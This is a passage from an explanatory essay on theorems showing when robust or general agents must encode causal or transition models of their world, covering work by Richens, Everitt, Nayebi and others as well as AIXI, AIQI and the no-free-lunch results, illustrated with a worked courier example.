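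In larger worlds, each comparison depends on all the states an action might lead to, weighted by their values, so we can infer even less from it about any one probability. A ranking of actions is therefore much less than a world model in the sense used so far, because nobody could use it to predict what an action will do.

### Changing the assumptions

The uniform prior matters less than it seems. Harwood and colleagues prove that an optimal policy can reveal at most n log₂ m bits under any prior, because there are only mⁿ possible policies. It reveals exactly that much whenever the prior treats all actions alike.

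Otherwise, the information an observer gains by learning the optimal policy can be lower than the limit. The courier in the opening section has one decision and two routes, so the limit is one bit. The bridge is the better route if it succeeds more than 60 per cent of the time. An observer who considers all success rates equally likely gains 0.97 bits on average by learning which route is best. An observer who is already 95 per cent sure that the bridge is best gains only 0.29 bits on average.

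The uniform prior also describes an unusual world, in which any action might lead to any state. By contrast, a taxi can reach only the next intersection in one move, and a Sokoban box moves one square at a time. When moves are local like this, several actions are often equally good. On an even street grid, a taxi going three blocks east and two blocks north has ten equally short routes, so its choice among them reflects nothing about the city.

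If the agent can see the whole state and either discounts later rewards or maximises their long-run average, there is always an optimal policy that takes a fixed action in each state, so requiring such a policy doesn't reduce the reward the agent can achieve. If it adds up rewards over a fixed number of steps, the best action can also depend on how many steps remain, and the theorem then applies only to the best of the fixed policies. A policy that acts at random can reveal more about the world than an optimal one. If a courier takes the bridge on 70 per cent of mornings because the bridge succeeds 70 per cent of the time, anyone who counts its trips can learn that figure, but the courier earns an average of 6.7 a day instead of 7. The amount of information in an agent's behaviour is therefore a poor measure of its performance.

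An agent that sees only part of the state may need to remember earlier observations, and its policy then needs an entry for each remembered sequence. With 20 possible observations and 5 actions, a policy that uses the last two observations has 400 entries and can carry up to 929 bits. Harwood and colleagues leave open how many of those bits an optimal policy would use, and they have no result yet for policies that are good but not optimal.

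### Interventions and causal graphs

A card for the pump is useless if a mechanic reverses the controls, just as the integral controller failed when an electrician swapped its wiring. An agent that kept succeeding after such changes would have to reflect what causes what in its world.

A *causal graph* has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. A *causal model* adds the probability of each variable's values, given the values of its direct causes. An *intervention* changes how a variable gets its value without changing how the other variables get theirs. For example, smoke is usually a sign of fire, but making smoke with a machine doesn't make a fire more likely (Levine 2026, *Math for AI safety*).

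Suppose that queues and police officers tend to appear together on the courier's bridge. The officers may cause the queues by stopping drivers, or the queues may bring the officers. Records of ordinary mornings can fit both explanations equally well. But if the city withdrew its officers, queues would become rarer only in the first case.

### The theorem for changing worlds

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that an agent with one fixed objective must have learned an approximate causal model if it keeps its regret low under a large enough set of interventions. Regret here is the gap between the agent's expected utility and the best achievable after the intervention. The main conditions are:

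- The agent receives a description of the intervention and responds with a policy.
- Its regret is at most δ for every *local* intervention, which changes a variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing or reversing its value. This includes mixtures, in which one of several interventions happens with known probabilities, and cases where some of the agent's inputs are hidden.
- The agent's decision does not affect the environment variables on which its utility depends.
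- No single policy is best for every possible distribution of the environment's variables.
- Each variable has finitely many values, and the variables include every common cause of any two of them.

Someone who knows the agent's utility function can then work out the causal graph and its probabilities from the agent's policies. The graph includes every variable that affects the utility, directly or through other variables. The graph and probabilities are exact if the regret is zero. If the regret is small, the errors grow in proportion to δ, and the graph may omit weak causal links. The theorem holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely balanced, such as one where a variable affects how much the utility varies but never its average.

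Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a causal model is enough to find good policies after any such change. The same model is enough for any other objective that depends on the same variables. MuZero's model can leave out whatever doesn't affect its reward in the world it trains in. An agent that has to cope with all these interventions can leave out much less, because a change can make a previously irrelevant detail matter.

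### Recovering a causal model from a courier

A small example shows how the proof works. A parcel that crosses the bridge earns 10 if it meets no queue and 0 if it does. The courier also pays a toll of 1 if an officer is at the bridge. The road is still worth 6. The courier must choose between the bridge and the road before it can see the bridge. An officer is there on 40 per cent of ordinary mornings, and a queue forms on half of the mornings with an officer and a fifth of those without. An observer knows the payoffs but none of these frequencies.

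The observer first wants to find p, the chance of a queue when the city has withdrawn its officers. The bridge is then worth 10(1 − p) and the road is worth 6. The courier takes the bridge, so the observer learns only that p is below 0.4. To learn more, the observer uses a mixture. With probability q, the city just withdraws the officers. Otherwise, it also blocks traffic so that a queue is certain. The courier knows q but not which of the two will happen, so the bridge is worth 10q(1 − p). As q rises, the courier switches from the road to the bridge when this value reaches 6. If it switches at q = 0.75, then 1 − p = 0.8, so p is 0.2.

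The observer then repeats the experiment with an officer always on the bridge, this time mixing in mornings when the city keeps the traffic clear. The bridge is now worth 9 − 10qp′, where p′ is the chance of a queue with an officer present. The courier switches to the road at q = 0.6, so p′ is 0.5, which means that officers cause queues. Two more experiments, in which the city fixes whether there is a queue, show that an officer is there 40 per cent of the time in both cases, so queues have no effect on whether an officer is present.

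The table compares this world with one in which queues bring officers. Records of ordinary mornings would look the same in both.

| | Officers cause queues | Queues bring officers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a queue on an ordinary morning | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Chance of a queue with officers withdrawn | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Chance of a queue with an officer always there | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| q at which the courier switches, officers withdrawn | 0.75 | 0.88 |
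| q at which the courier switches, officer always there | 0.60 | 0.94 |

A courier with the right statistics but the wrong causal graph makes mistakes. Suppose officers cause queues, the city withdraws the officers, and q is 0.8. The bridge is worth 6.4, but a courier that believes queues bring officers values it at 5.44 and takes the road. More training on ordinary mornings would not help. Richens and Everitt conclude more generally that a learner can adapt reliably only if its training data and built-in assumptions together determine the causal structure. A designer who wants a robust agent must therefore give it experience of interventions or some knowledge of causes.

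Each of the courier's choices is still only a comparison, like an entry on the pump attendant's card, but the observer can turn these comparisons into measurements by varying q. Similarly, Wentworth's greenhouse controller needed the exact chance of frost because it might face any electricity price.

The measurements become less precise if the courier makes mistakes. A courier with a regret of up to 0.2 could switch anywhere between q = 0.725 and q = 0.775, so the observer could conclude only that p is between 0.17 and 0.23. If the regret could be as high as 0.4, the range for p would be 0.14 to 0.25.

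When causes form longer chains, the observer works backwards from the utility. For example, if football matches caused officers to appear, the observer could use the known effect of officers on queues to work out how often officers appear on match days.

Richens and Everitt tested this method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables and a choice between two actions. Their simulated agents chose at random whenever the worse action was within the permitted regret. When the permitted regret was 30 per cent of the normal difference in value between the two actions, the method found the right causal graph about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers computed the agents' choices from the true environment, so the experiment shows that the method can work with imperfect agents, but it does not show that training produces agents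 with causal models.

### How many changes the agent must handle

The theorem assumes an extremely robust agent. An experimenter can give the environment any distribution by mixing interventions that fix every variable, and the agent has to do well under every such distribution. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”*, an explanatory essay, objects that the agent becomes less realistic as the set of interventions grows.

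Richens and Everitt acknowledge this limitation but expect that an agent that can handle fewer changes must still have some causal knowledge. That is plausible, but the knowledge it lacks may be important. Suppose the courier only had to cope with the city fixing whether there is an officer or a queue, without mixtures. It would choose the same routes in both worlds in the table, so it could perform perfectly without knowing which way the arrow points.

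The recovery method also assumes that an observer can ask about as many interventions as necessary and learn the agent's exact policy each time. Levine lists as an open problem how many experiments an observer would need if each revealed only a single action.

### How the agent learns of a change

The essay's other objection to the set-up is that the agent is told about each intervention directly, as if from outside the world. Real agents usually have to notice changes for themselves. One exception is Richens and Everitt's example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. The doctor knows what has changed but can't experiment on the patients to learn the treatment's effects.

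Richens and Everitt reply that coping with an unannounced change is strictly harder. An agent that can cope without an announcement would do equally well with one, since it could ignore the announcement, so the theorem applies to that agent too. This reasoning is sound, but some agents cannot meet the theorem's conditions without announcements. The courier chooses its route before it can see the bridge. If nobody tells it what the city has done, it has to act the same way in every case, so it will sometimes be wrong however much it knows about causes.

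Later work examines agents that have to find out about changes. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that observe only their own experience, so any information about which world they are in has to be in their memory. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a planner that keeps probabilities for the possible changes as well as for the possible states. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) is among the papers that keep the original definition of an agent as a map from interventions to policies.

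### What the recovered model implies about the agent

The essay also calls the term "world model" misleading here, because the theorem concerns behaviour and the agent might not use the recovered model internally. Levine likewise notes that the theorem does not establish how, or whether, the agent represents the model. A courier could encode the same information by storing the four switching points from the table's first column and its two further experiments instead of any probabilities.

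The recovered model also depends on the observer's choice of variables. The essay imagines questioning a person or a language model about health, first using sodium intake and blood pressure, then using dietary habits and cardiovascular risk. The answers would give two causal models, and neither has to match the concepts that the person or language model uses. This is a good reason to treat the result as an implicit model that an observer can recover, not as evidence for the separate component that the agent-like structure problem requires.

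The observer also needs to know the agent's objective. Suppose a courier switches at q = 0.75 when the city withdraws the officers. If the road is worth 6 to it, the chance of a queue is 0.2, but if the road is worth 5, the chance is 0.33. Levine points out that an observer cannot in general determine both what an agent wants and what it believes from its behaviour alone.

The theorem also does not imply that designers should build causal graphs into their agents. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) reports that a learned model without a graph predicted unfamiliar conditions as accurately as one with a graph when both could observe the whole environment. The graph helped when they could observe only part of it.

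### Weaker conditions

Richens and Everitt's theorem excludes agents whose actions change the variables that matter to them, which rules out most robots. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this restriction, as Richens and Everitt expected someone could. The new result covers, for example, a factory robot that moves around, uses tools and transforms products.

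*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes two other conditions in a related setting, where an agent must be competent at many goals. The agent may act at random, and its regret must be low only on average. Nayebi notes that both his theorem and Richens and Everitt's recover the effects of interventions but not *counterfactuals*, which concern what would have happened in a particular case. An observer could learn from the courier how often officers cause queues, but not whether yesterday's late parcel would have arrived on time if the officer had stayed at home.

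## Many goals: recovering a model from what an agent does

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) varies the agent's goal within a fixed world, whereas Richens and Everitt had varied the world under a fixed objective a year earlier. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved that if an agent pursues enough different goals reasonably well, an observer who sees only its choices can work out the transition probabilities of its environment. A planner uses a model and a goal to find a policy, and an observer who knows an agent's model and policy can often infer its goal. The new theorem covers the remaining case, inferring the model from the policy and the goals. The researchers conclude that an agent cannot become general without a model of its world.

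### Goals with many steps

The environment in the theorem is a Markov decision process without a reward function. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other.

A goal consists of sub-goals. Each sub-goal is to reach certain states or take certain actions, either now, at the next step, or eventually. The agent has to achieve the sub-goals in order, and some goals can be met by any of several sequences. In one example, a maintenance robot has to fix a faulty machine or else find an engineer and report the fault. The repair takes a fixed series of actions, each of which must have the right result. Whether the robot should attempt the repair depends on how difficult it is and how likely the robot is to find an engineer.

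The *depth* n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent has a *failure rate* of δ up to depth n if its chance of achieving each goal of that depth or less is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. For example, if the best possible robot succeeds 80 per cent of the time, a robot with a δ of 0.25 must succeed at least 60 per cent of the time.

### The bound on the error

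Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and let P̂ be the observer's estimate of it from the agent's choices. For any depth above 1, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and the agent is perfect, the error is at most 0.1 at a depth of 51 and 0.05 at a depth of 201. Halving the bound takes about four times the depth. A δ of 0.75, which lets the agent succeed only a quarter as often as the best possible agent, doubles the bound, to 0.1 at a depth of 201. Even an agent this poor must reflect its world accurately if it does no worse at very long goals.

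If P is 0 or 1, the bound is zero for any δ below 1. P is always 0 or 1 on city streets, because turning left at a given corner always leads to the same next corner. A taxi agent that met the theorem's conditions would need an exact street map, so the network with the incoherent map of Manhattan cannot have met them. Requiring δ to be below 1 is strict, because an agent that fails completely at even one achievable goal has a δ of 1.

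The tests in the proof can fail to reveal that an agent's model leaves out a rare event. At a depth of 201, they involve 100 tries, and an event with a probability below about 0.7 per cent will more likely than not occur in none of them. An agent that wrongly believed such an event to be impossible would still make the right choice in every test, even if the event were as serious as the collapse of a bridge.

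### The proof as a series of bets

Suppose an observer wants to find out how often the courier delivers a parcel on time when it uses the bridge. The true probability is 0.7. The observer gives the courier the goal of ringing a bell or blowing a whistle, then making ten deliveries by the bridge. To meet the goal, at most k of the ten must be on time if the courier rang the bell, and more than k if it blew the whistle. The first action only commits the courier to one of these two bets.

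| k | Chance of at most k on time | Chance of more than k on time | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | more than 5 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | more than 6 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | at most 7 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | at most 8 |

The courier switches from the whistle to the bell at k = 7, so the observer estimates the probability at 7/10. This matches the true probability exactly only by luck, since any probability between about 0.64 and 0.74 would produce the same switch. More deliveries narrow the range. Each delivery adds two sub-goals, crossing the bridge and getting the right result, and the opening signal adds one more, so ten deliveries make a goal of depth 21 and 100 make one of depth 201.

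The courier can always get back to the start of the bridge eventually, and the goal has no time limit, so these chances depend only on the crossings.

An imperfect courier gives a less precise answer. With a δ of 0.5, it may take any bet that is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It can then choose either bet at k = 6 and k = 7, so it may switch at 6, 7 or 8. The observer learns only that the estimate should be roughly between 0.6 and 0.8.

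Varying k turns the courier's choices into a measurement, much as varying the price of electricity did in Wentworth's repaired regulator theorem. The proof needs only about as many goals per transition as there are tries, so the agent doesn't have to be competent at every goal of that depth.

The observer has to repeat the process for every transition. An environment with a million states and two actions has about two trillion combinations of state, action and next state. The observer can find each switching point quickly by repeatedly halving the range of k, but would still have to ask trillions of questions. Richens and colleagues hope to use recovered models to oversee capable agents, but leave methods that would work at such a scale to future research.

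### Reading a model from simulated agents

The researchers tested the idea in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible results in any state. Their agents took random actions for 500 to 10,000 steps, estimated the transition probabilities, and used the estimates to plan. The recovery program received only the agents' choices.

It used a simpler type of bet, on streaks. The courier might have to choose between aiming for several on-time deliveries in a row and aiming for one late delivery. The probability is 0.34 for three on-time deliveries in a row, 0.24 for four, and 0.3 for one late delivery. The courier therefore chooses the streak when it requires three on-time deliveries, but the late delivery when the streak requires four. Only an on-time probability between about 0.68 and 0.72 fits both choices.

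The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Agent's experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 steps | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 steps | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 steps | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The error that remains at a depth of 600 probably comes from the agents themselves. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times on average. If an outcome has a one-in-five chance, an estimate of that chance based on 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03.

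All the agents failed completely at some goals, so their δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still worked because their average performance was good, which is encouraging for its use on real agents. But these agents had explicit models from the start, so the experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent's choices, but it doesn't test whether model-free training produces one.

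### Agents with only immediate goals

At a depth of 1, the bound is useless because n − 1 is zero. This could have been a weakness of the proof, so Richens and colleagues proved a second theorem. It shows that when an agent's goals all concern the next state, its choices place no limit on any transition probability, even if the agent is optimal.

To choose well, the agent only has to know which action is most likely to lead to the states it wants. The pump attendant's card recorded such rankings but no probabilities. The proof considers worlds in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, whatever those effects are, so an observer cannot rule out any probability. The argument also works if the actions differ very slightly, in the same direction as in the real world. The optimal agent would then make the same choices in both worlds, although the probabilities could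 be completely different.

This exception means that an agent can succeed at a great variety of goals without a model of its world. Success requires a model only if the goals also require the agent to judge how likely things are. The long goals in the first theorem require such judgments because they involve counting repeated tries.

### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and can see the whole state. Cifuentes (2026) removed both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

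If the agent may act at random, δ has to be below 0.5. An agent allowed to fail half the time could meet that standard by tossing a coin for every bet, and the observer would learn nothing. Below that limit, the observer looks for the k at which the agent begins to favour "at most k". The guarantee is weaker than before, since for P = 0.5, a δ of 0.2 and 100 tries, the error can be up to 0.087, compared with 0.056 for an agent that does not randomise.

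The theorem also holds if the agent sees only part of the state, or even none of it. A blindfolded courier can still succeed at the bets by giving its opening signal and then wandering at random, which will eventually take it across the bridge as many times as necessary. The courier uses its knowledge only to choose the signal, and it may achieve the goal without finding out that it has.

Cifuentes recognises that this result is odd, and explains that the test goals depend on the world only through the one probability they measure. If the goals concerned what the agent observes, and all states looked the same, an optimal agent would not need to know any transition probabilities. A penalty for taking a long time might also overturn the result, because wandering is slow.

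Cifuentes proved that the original theorem can be made less demanding, because bets between just two sequences, such as bets on streaks, are enough. "At most 7 of 10 on time" is a more complicated goal, since every order of on-time and late deliveries counts as a separate sequence and the two bets together include 1,024 of them. For an optimal agent, the error also shrinks faster with depth, roughly in proportion to (log n)/n instead of 1/√n.

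### Average performance and memory

A limit on δ for every goal is hard to check and easy to violate. Nayebi assumes only low average regret on the test bets. At k = 7, the courier's two bets have probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38, so a courier that always took the worse one would lose 38 per cent of its achievable success. A courier whose regret on such bets is 3.8 per cent therefore takes the worse one only a tenth of the time. The conclusion is also weaker, because the recovered probabilities are accurate only on average and the agent can be badly wrong about a few transitions.

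Nayebi's results for partly hidden worlds concern what the agent has to remember. Suppose the radio warns of ice on half of all mornings, and every morning looks the same by the time the courier reaches the bridge. A delivery is on time with probability 0.2 if there is ice and 0.9 otherwise. The courier must bet on whether today's delivery will be on time.

If the courier's memory is the same on both kinds of morning, it has to bet the same way on both. Its best rule is then always to bet on "on time", which is right on 20 per cent of icy mornings, while the other bet would be right on 80 per cent. Averaged over all mornings, its regret is 0.375. A courier with any lower regret must have kept some trace of the warning. We can infer more about an agent's internal state from this result than from a theorem about its policy, although the trace may take any form.

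An observer can't learn the size of a probability from a simple bet on success or failure, because the courier bets on "on time" whether the chance is 0.7 or 0.95. Nayebi proves that in some partly hidden worlds no collection of such bets is enough. He instead lets the agent choose between the event and a lottery with known odds. Suppose there are ten lotteries, with chances of winning from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.1. A courier facing a bridge with a reliability of 0.7 prefers the bridge to the first seven lotteries and the last three lotteries to the bridge, so the observer can estimate the reliability as 7/10. If the courier makes no mistakes, the typical error with ten lotteries is at most 0.05.

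A bet of this kind can concern a single step, so recovering a model does not require a long horizon. In the theorem of Richens and colleagues, immediate goals reveal nothing because they provide no known odds to compare an action with.

### One failure rate for every depth

Richens and colleagues point out that their bound goes to zero as n grows, for any δ below 1. An agent that could pursue goals of unlimited length would therefore need a perfect model, even if its failure rate were high. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that imperfect agents without memory cannot stay within any such failure rate.

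Suppose an agent falls 1 per cent short of the best possible success rate at some goal. The observer sets a new goal of achieving the old one 69 times, returning to the start between attempts. The agent's success rate is then at most 0.99⁶⁹ of the best possible, which is just under half. With 230 repetitions, it is under a tenth. For any limit δ below 1 on the agent's shortfall, enough repetitions will make the agent exceed it. The proof assumes that the agent treats each repetition as it would treat the goal on its own, so it does not cover agents that remember their mistakes and correct them.

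The original theorem still holds, because it applies to a fixed depth and failure rate. But the guarantee may get worse with depth instead of better. If an agent lost 1 per cent of its achievable success with each additional sub-goal, the bound for P = 0.5 would fall to a minimum of 0.12 at a depth of about 100, then rise to 0.39 by a depth of 501.

Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time. The agent bets on whether the transition will happen exactly r times or exactly r + 1 times in n tries. An auditor who knows the true probability, perhaps from a simulator, checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with it at a given δ. If they are, the estimate from those choices satisfies

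|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

With 100 tries, a P of 0.5 and a δ of 0.1, the error is at most 0.037, compared with 0.053 from the original bound. But the second term does not shrink with more tries, so the original bound is better for very long goals.

In a maze with 625 cells, the researchers placed a key and a door at transitions that passed the test, and a pen and paper at transitions that failed it. The agent found near-optimal routes to the key and the door, but often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper. This suggests that the test can identify where an agent is reliable. The auditor cannot learn anything new about the world from the test, since they have to know the true probabilities beforehand.

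The observer needs some outside reference of this kind unless they already know that the agent is competent. Lu and colleagues prove that one can invent a false world in which an incompetent agent's choices look good. For example, a courier that switches from the whistle to the bell at k = 9 is wrong if the bridge's reliability is 0.7, but would be right if it were 0.9. Similarly, Richens and colleagues describe how their procedure recovers an agent's own model, whether or not it matches the world, if the agent acts competently by that model's standards.

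### Models that cover only some actions

Even a competent agent may know little about actions it has no reason to take. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, who include Richens, account for this in their version of the theorem in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026). They define an *affordance* as a pair of a state and an action in which the action does what the agent intends. For example, picking up a block is an affordance for a gripper beside the block, but not for one across the room. They prove that an agent competent at long tasks must encode accurate transition probabilities for its affordances. The theorem does not imply that the agent's predictions about other actions are accurate.

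Their theorem also tolerates occasional bad failures, provided that failing at one task does not make failing at another more likely. That assumption is doubtful, because a single false belief about the bridge would spoil many of the courier's bets at once.

With a partial model, planning can take much less computation. If a task takes six steps and there are 20 actions to consider at each, there are 64 million possible sequences. If only four actions are worth considering at each step, there are 4,096. Khetarpal and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm that had to move coloured blocks close together. A language model predicted the results of actions, and in one version it first listed which actions were possible.

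With three blocks, the version with the list finished in five steps on average, while the other had not finished after ten. With seven blocks, the version with the list had an average reward of 0.21, and the other had −0.84. These averages cover only four runs, and they support the claim about planning more than the theorem. The researchers supplied the model, so they did not test whether a competent agent would have acquired one.

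### Whether general agents can be model-free

Richens and colleagues argue that because a general agent has to learn a world model anyway, a main reason for preferring model-free methods disappears. But "model-free" describes how an agent learns, which their theorem leaves open. The theorem requires only that a general agent's choices contain a model, however the agent was trained. The Sokoban network acquired an implicit model through model-free training, and the researchers themselves cite similar evidence. Whether model-free training is more efficient than learning an explicit model depends on data and computing power. The earlier results on Q-learning and linear control favour explicit models when data are scarce, but they do not imply that explicit models are better in every environment.

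The choice of test goals is a more serious problem. Asking whether more than 70 of 100 deliveries will be on time is very nearly asking for the probability that a delivery is on time, so good answers naturally contain it. A household robot could cook and clean well without being good at such bets. Richens and colleagues reply that the proof needs only a small set of simple goals and that many other sets would probably work. The bets on streaks are one example, but they too are bets on a single transition. Nayebi concedes more generally that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

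The theorem is therefore most relevant to agents whose ordinary work resembles the bets. The maintenance robot's work does, because it has to weigh the chance of a successful repair against the chance of finding an engineer. The robot needs a fairly exact estimate of its chance of success if the chance of finding an engineer varies a great deal from day to day, but hardly needs one if the engineer is always next door. So an agent that handles many different risks well plausibly has an accurate model of them, but the accuracy depends on how much its alternatives vary, and nobody has measured that for real tasks.

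Richens and colleagues also state that they do not show the agent uses the model to plan. As with the theorem for changing worlds, the agent could store a table of switching points instead. In the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the table would need 2,000 numbers, one for each transition probability, so it would be the same model in a different notation. The number of possible goals grows too fast with depth for a table to cover them all, so an agent that handles them all must compute its answers from something more compact. A world model that it consults is an obvious candidate, but the theorem doesn't exclude other designs.

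Two of the assumptions limit the conclusion further. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, so the theorem doesn't cover agents that can make mistakes they can't undo, such as the robot at the top of the staircase, which needs a model most. The transition probabilities must also stay the same. Richens and colleagues note, when comparing their theorem with the one for changing worlds, that an agent that can pursue every goal in an unchanging world may still not know what causes what.

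The courier must also commit to each bet with its first action. If it could make a hundred trial crossings before choosing between the bell and the whistle, it could start out knowing nothing about the bridge and still bet well, because it would remember the results. Richens and colleagues accept that agents must learn as they act when they cannot learn a good model beforehand.

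## AIXI: no physics supplied, only a prior

An agent that has to learn as it acts must begin with some idea of which worlds are likely. AIXI, an agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, is the extreme case because its designer supplies no account of the environment. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives shorter programs more weight, and discards programs that its experience contradicts.

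Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits the definition into one line, but it is easier to read in two:

weight of a history = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over all programs q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ

aₖ = arg max over aₖ of Σ over oₖrₖ … max over aₘ of Σ over oₘrₘ of [rₖ + … + rₘ] × weight of the history

The agent runs for m steps and is now at step k. At each step it takes an action a, then receives an observation o and a reward r. A *history* is the list of these actions, observations and rewards. U is a *universal machine*, a computer that can run any program. Each program q takes the agent's actions as input and prints observations and rewards, so each program is a candidate world. The program's length in bits is ℓ(q), and each extra bit halves its weight. These weights form the *universal prior*, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 for predicting sequences.

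AIXI needs no separate rule for updating on experience. The history in the first line includes everything that has already happened, so any program whose output contradicts it drops out of the sum. AIXI also needs no special treatment of chance. For example, a bridge that fails 30 per cent of the time corresponds to a large family of programs, each with its own fixed record of successes and failures.

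The second line describes planning, much as the Bellman equation does, but with whole histories in place of states. AIXI averages over what might happen after each action, assumes it will choose the best action at every later step, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights. An agent built for one particular environment may do better there. The designer still has to choose the rewards, the possible actions and observations, the machine U, and either a lifetime or a discounting scheme.

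### A choice between two towns

Suppose only two programs fit everything a courier has seen in a new town. In both, taking the road earns 6 a day. In the first, which is 100 bits long, the bridge is always closed and trying it earns 0. In the second, which is 102 bits long, the bridge is always open and taking it earns 10. The first has four times the weight of the second, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2.

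The bridge has an expected payoff of only 2 on the first day, but trying it would show which town the courier is in. If n days remain, trying it first earns 10n with probability 0.2. Otherwise it earns nothing on the first day and 6 on each day after that. The expected total is 6.8n − 4.8, compared with 6n for always taking the road.

| Days left | Road every day | Bridge on the first day |
|---|---|---|
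| 5 | 30 | 29.2 |
| 10 | 60 | 63.2 |
| 20 | 120 | 131.2 |

AIXI therefore tries the bridge if more than six days remain. After one crossing, only one of the programs still fits the history, and AIXI takes the better route from then on. It explores because information leads to more reward later, so it needs no bonus for trying new things.

The result depends heavily on the lengths of the programs. If the second program were five bits longer than the first, rather than two, AIXI would try the bridge only with more than 48 days left. The lengths depend on the machine U, because a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another.

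### Why nobody can run AIXI

To compute the weights, AIXI would have to determine which programs reproduce its history. Some programs run forever without printing anything more, and because of the halting problem, no general method can identify them all. A program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still print the right observation on the next one. Hutter describes AIXI as only *limit-computable*, meaning that a computer could keep revising its answer and approach the right one, but nobody could tell in general when it had reached it.

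Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, recall an old argument that no computable predictor, however clever, can do well in every computable world. For any such predictor, another program can run it and then do the opposite of what it predicts. That program is also a computable world, and the predictor is always wrong there.

Because AIXI is not computable, no program on its list of worlds describes a world that contains AIXI itself or another agent like it. Genewein and colleagues point to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) as an extension of the theory that allows for such worlds.

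Approximations of AIXI keep its general scheme but use fewer possible worlds or less planning. An early version, AIXItl, limits the length and running time of programs but was still far too slow to use. MC-AIXI-CTW replaces the set of all programs with a much smaller family of models, taken from a data-compression method, and plans with a sampled tree search similar to AlphaZero's. Hutter reports that this agent learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a version of Pac-Man by trial and error, without being told the rules.

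Large neural networks may be another way to approximate the prior. Ebtekar and colleagues cite an experiment in which a network trained on the output of random programs learned to predict roughly as Solomonoff's method would. Genewein and colleagues see some theoretical support here for training a very large predictor on varied data and adding planning to it, but they call the arguments incomplete and inconclusive.

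### A universal agent without a world model

AIXI uses an explicit world model, although no designer wrote it. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduced AIQI, the first agent proved optimal in such general environments without an explicit world model. AIQI resembles Q-learning more than planning.

AIQI predicts the total reward over the next H steps for each available action, and never predicts observations. It takes the action with the highest prediction, except when it explores by the ε-greedy rule. It makes these predictions with a weighted mixture of many *return-predictors*, and the weights change as the actual totals become known. Each total is known only H steps later, so AIQI adds totals to its record at least H steps apart.

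Kim and Lee prove that AIQI's expected reward eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best achievable from its current position. The proof assumes that the mixture contains the correct predictor of AIQI's rewards. This condition is strange because the rewards depend on AIQI's actions, which depend on the mixture. The known way to satisfy it uses a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle.

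Dropping the world model also has a disadvantage. Suppose AIQI learns from the records of a courier who crosses the bridge and then always gets lost. It will learn that crossing the bridge leads to a low reward, even if a better courier could cross it and deliver the parcel. If the records contain enough information, AIXI can learn from them how the town works and plan a better route. An agent with one reward signal can still do without an explicit world model, even in this very general setting, but AIQI needs a prior over return-predictors in place of AIXI's prior over worlds.

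### Whether the prior could go too

A designer might hope to drop the prior by treating all possibilities equally. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, showed what happens to search methods in that case. For any two methods a₁ and a₂,

Σ over f of P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ over f of P(d | f, m, a₂)

Here f assigns a value to every point in a finite set, m is the number of different points the method has tried, and d is the list of values it has found. The sum counts every possible f equally. All methods perform the same on this average, so a method that always moves towards higher values finds the highest value no faster than a method that moves towards lower ones.

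Suppose a town has three bridges, each open or closed, so there are eight possible towns. A courier who checks the bridges in any order finds the first open one on the first check in four of these towns, on the second in two and on the third in one. In the remaining town, every bridge is closed. The courier learns nothing about the other bridges from finding one closed.

The theorem fails when the towns have some structure. Igel and Toussaint found that all methods perform equally by every measure if and only if any two functions with the same values in a different arrangement are equally probable, and *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) gives the same condition. Suppose floods tend to close neighbouring bridges together. Then "closed, closed, open" is more probable than "closed, open, closed", so a courier who finds the first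 bridge closed does better to check the third next than the second.

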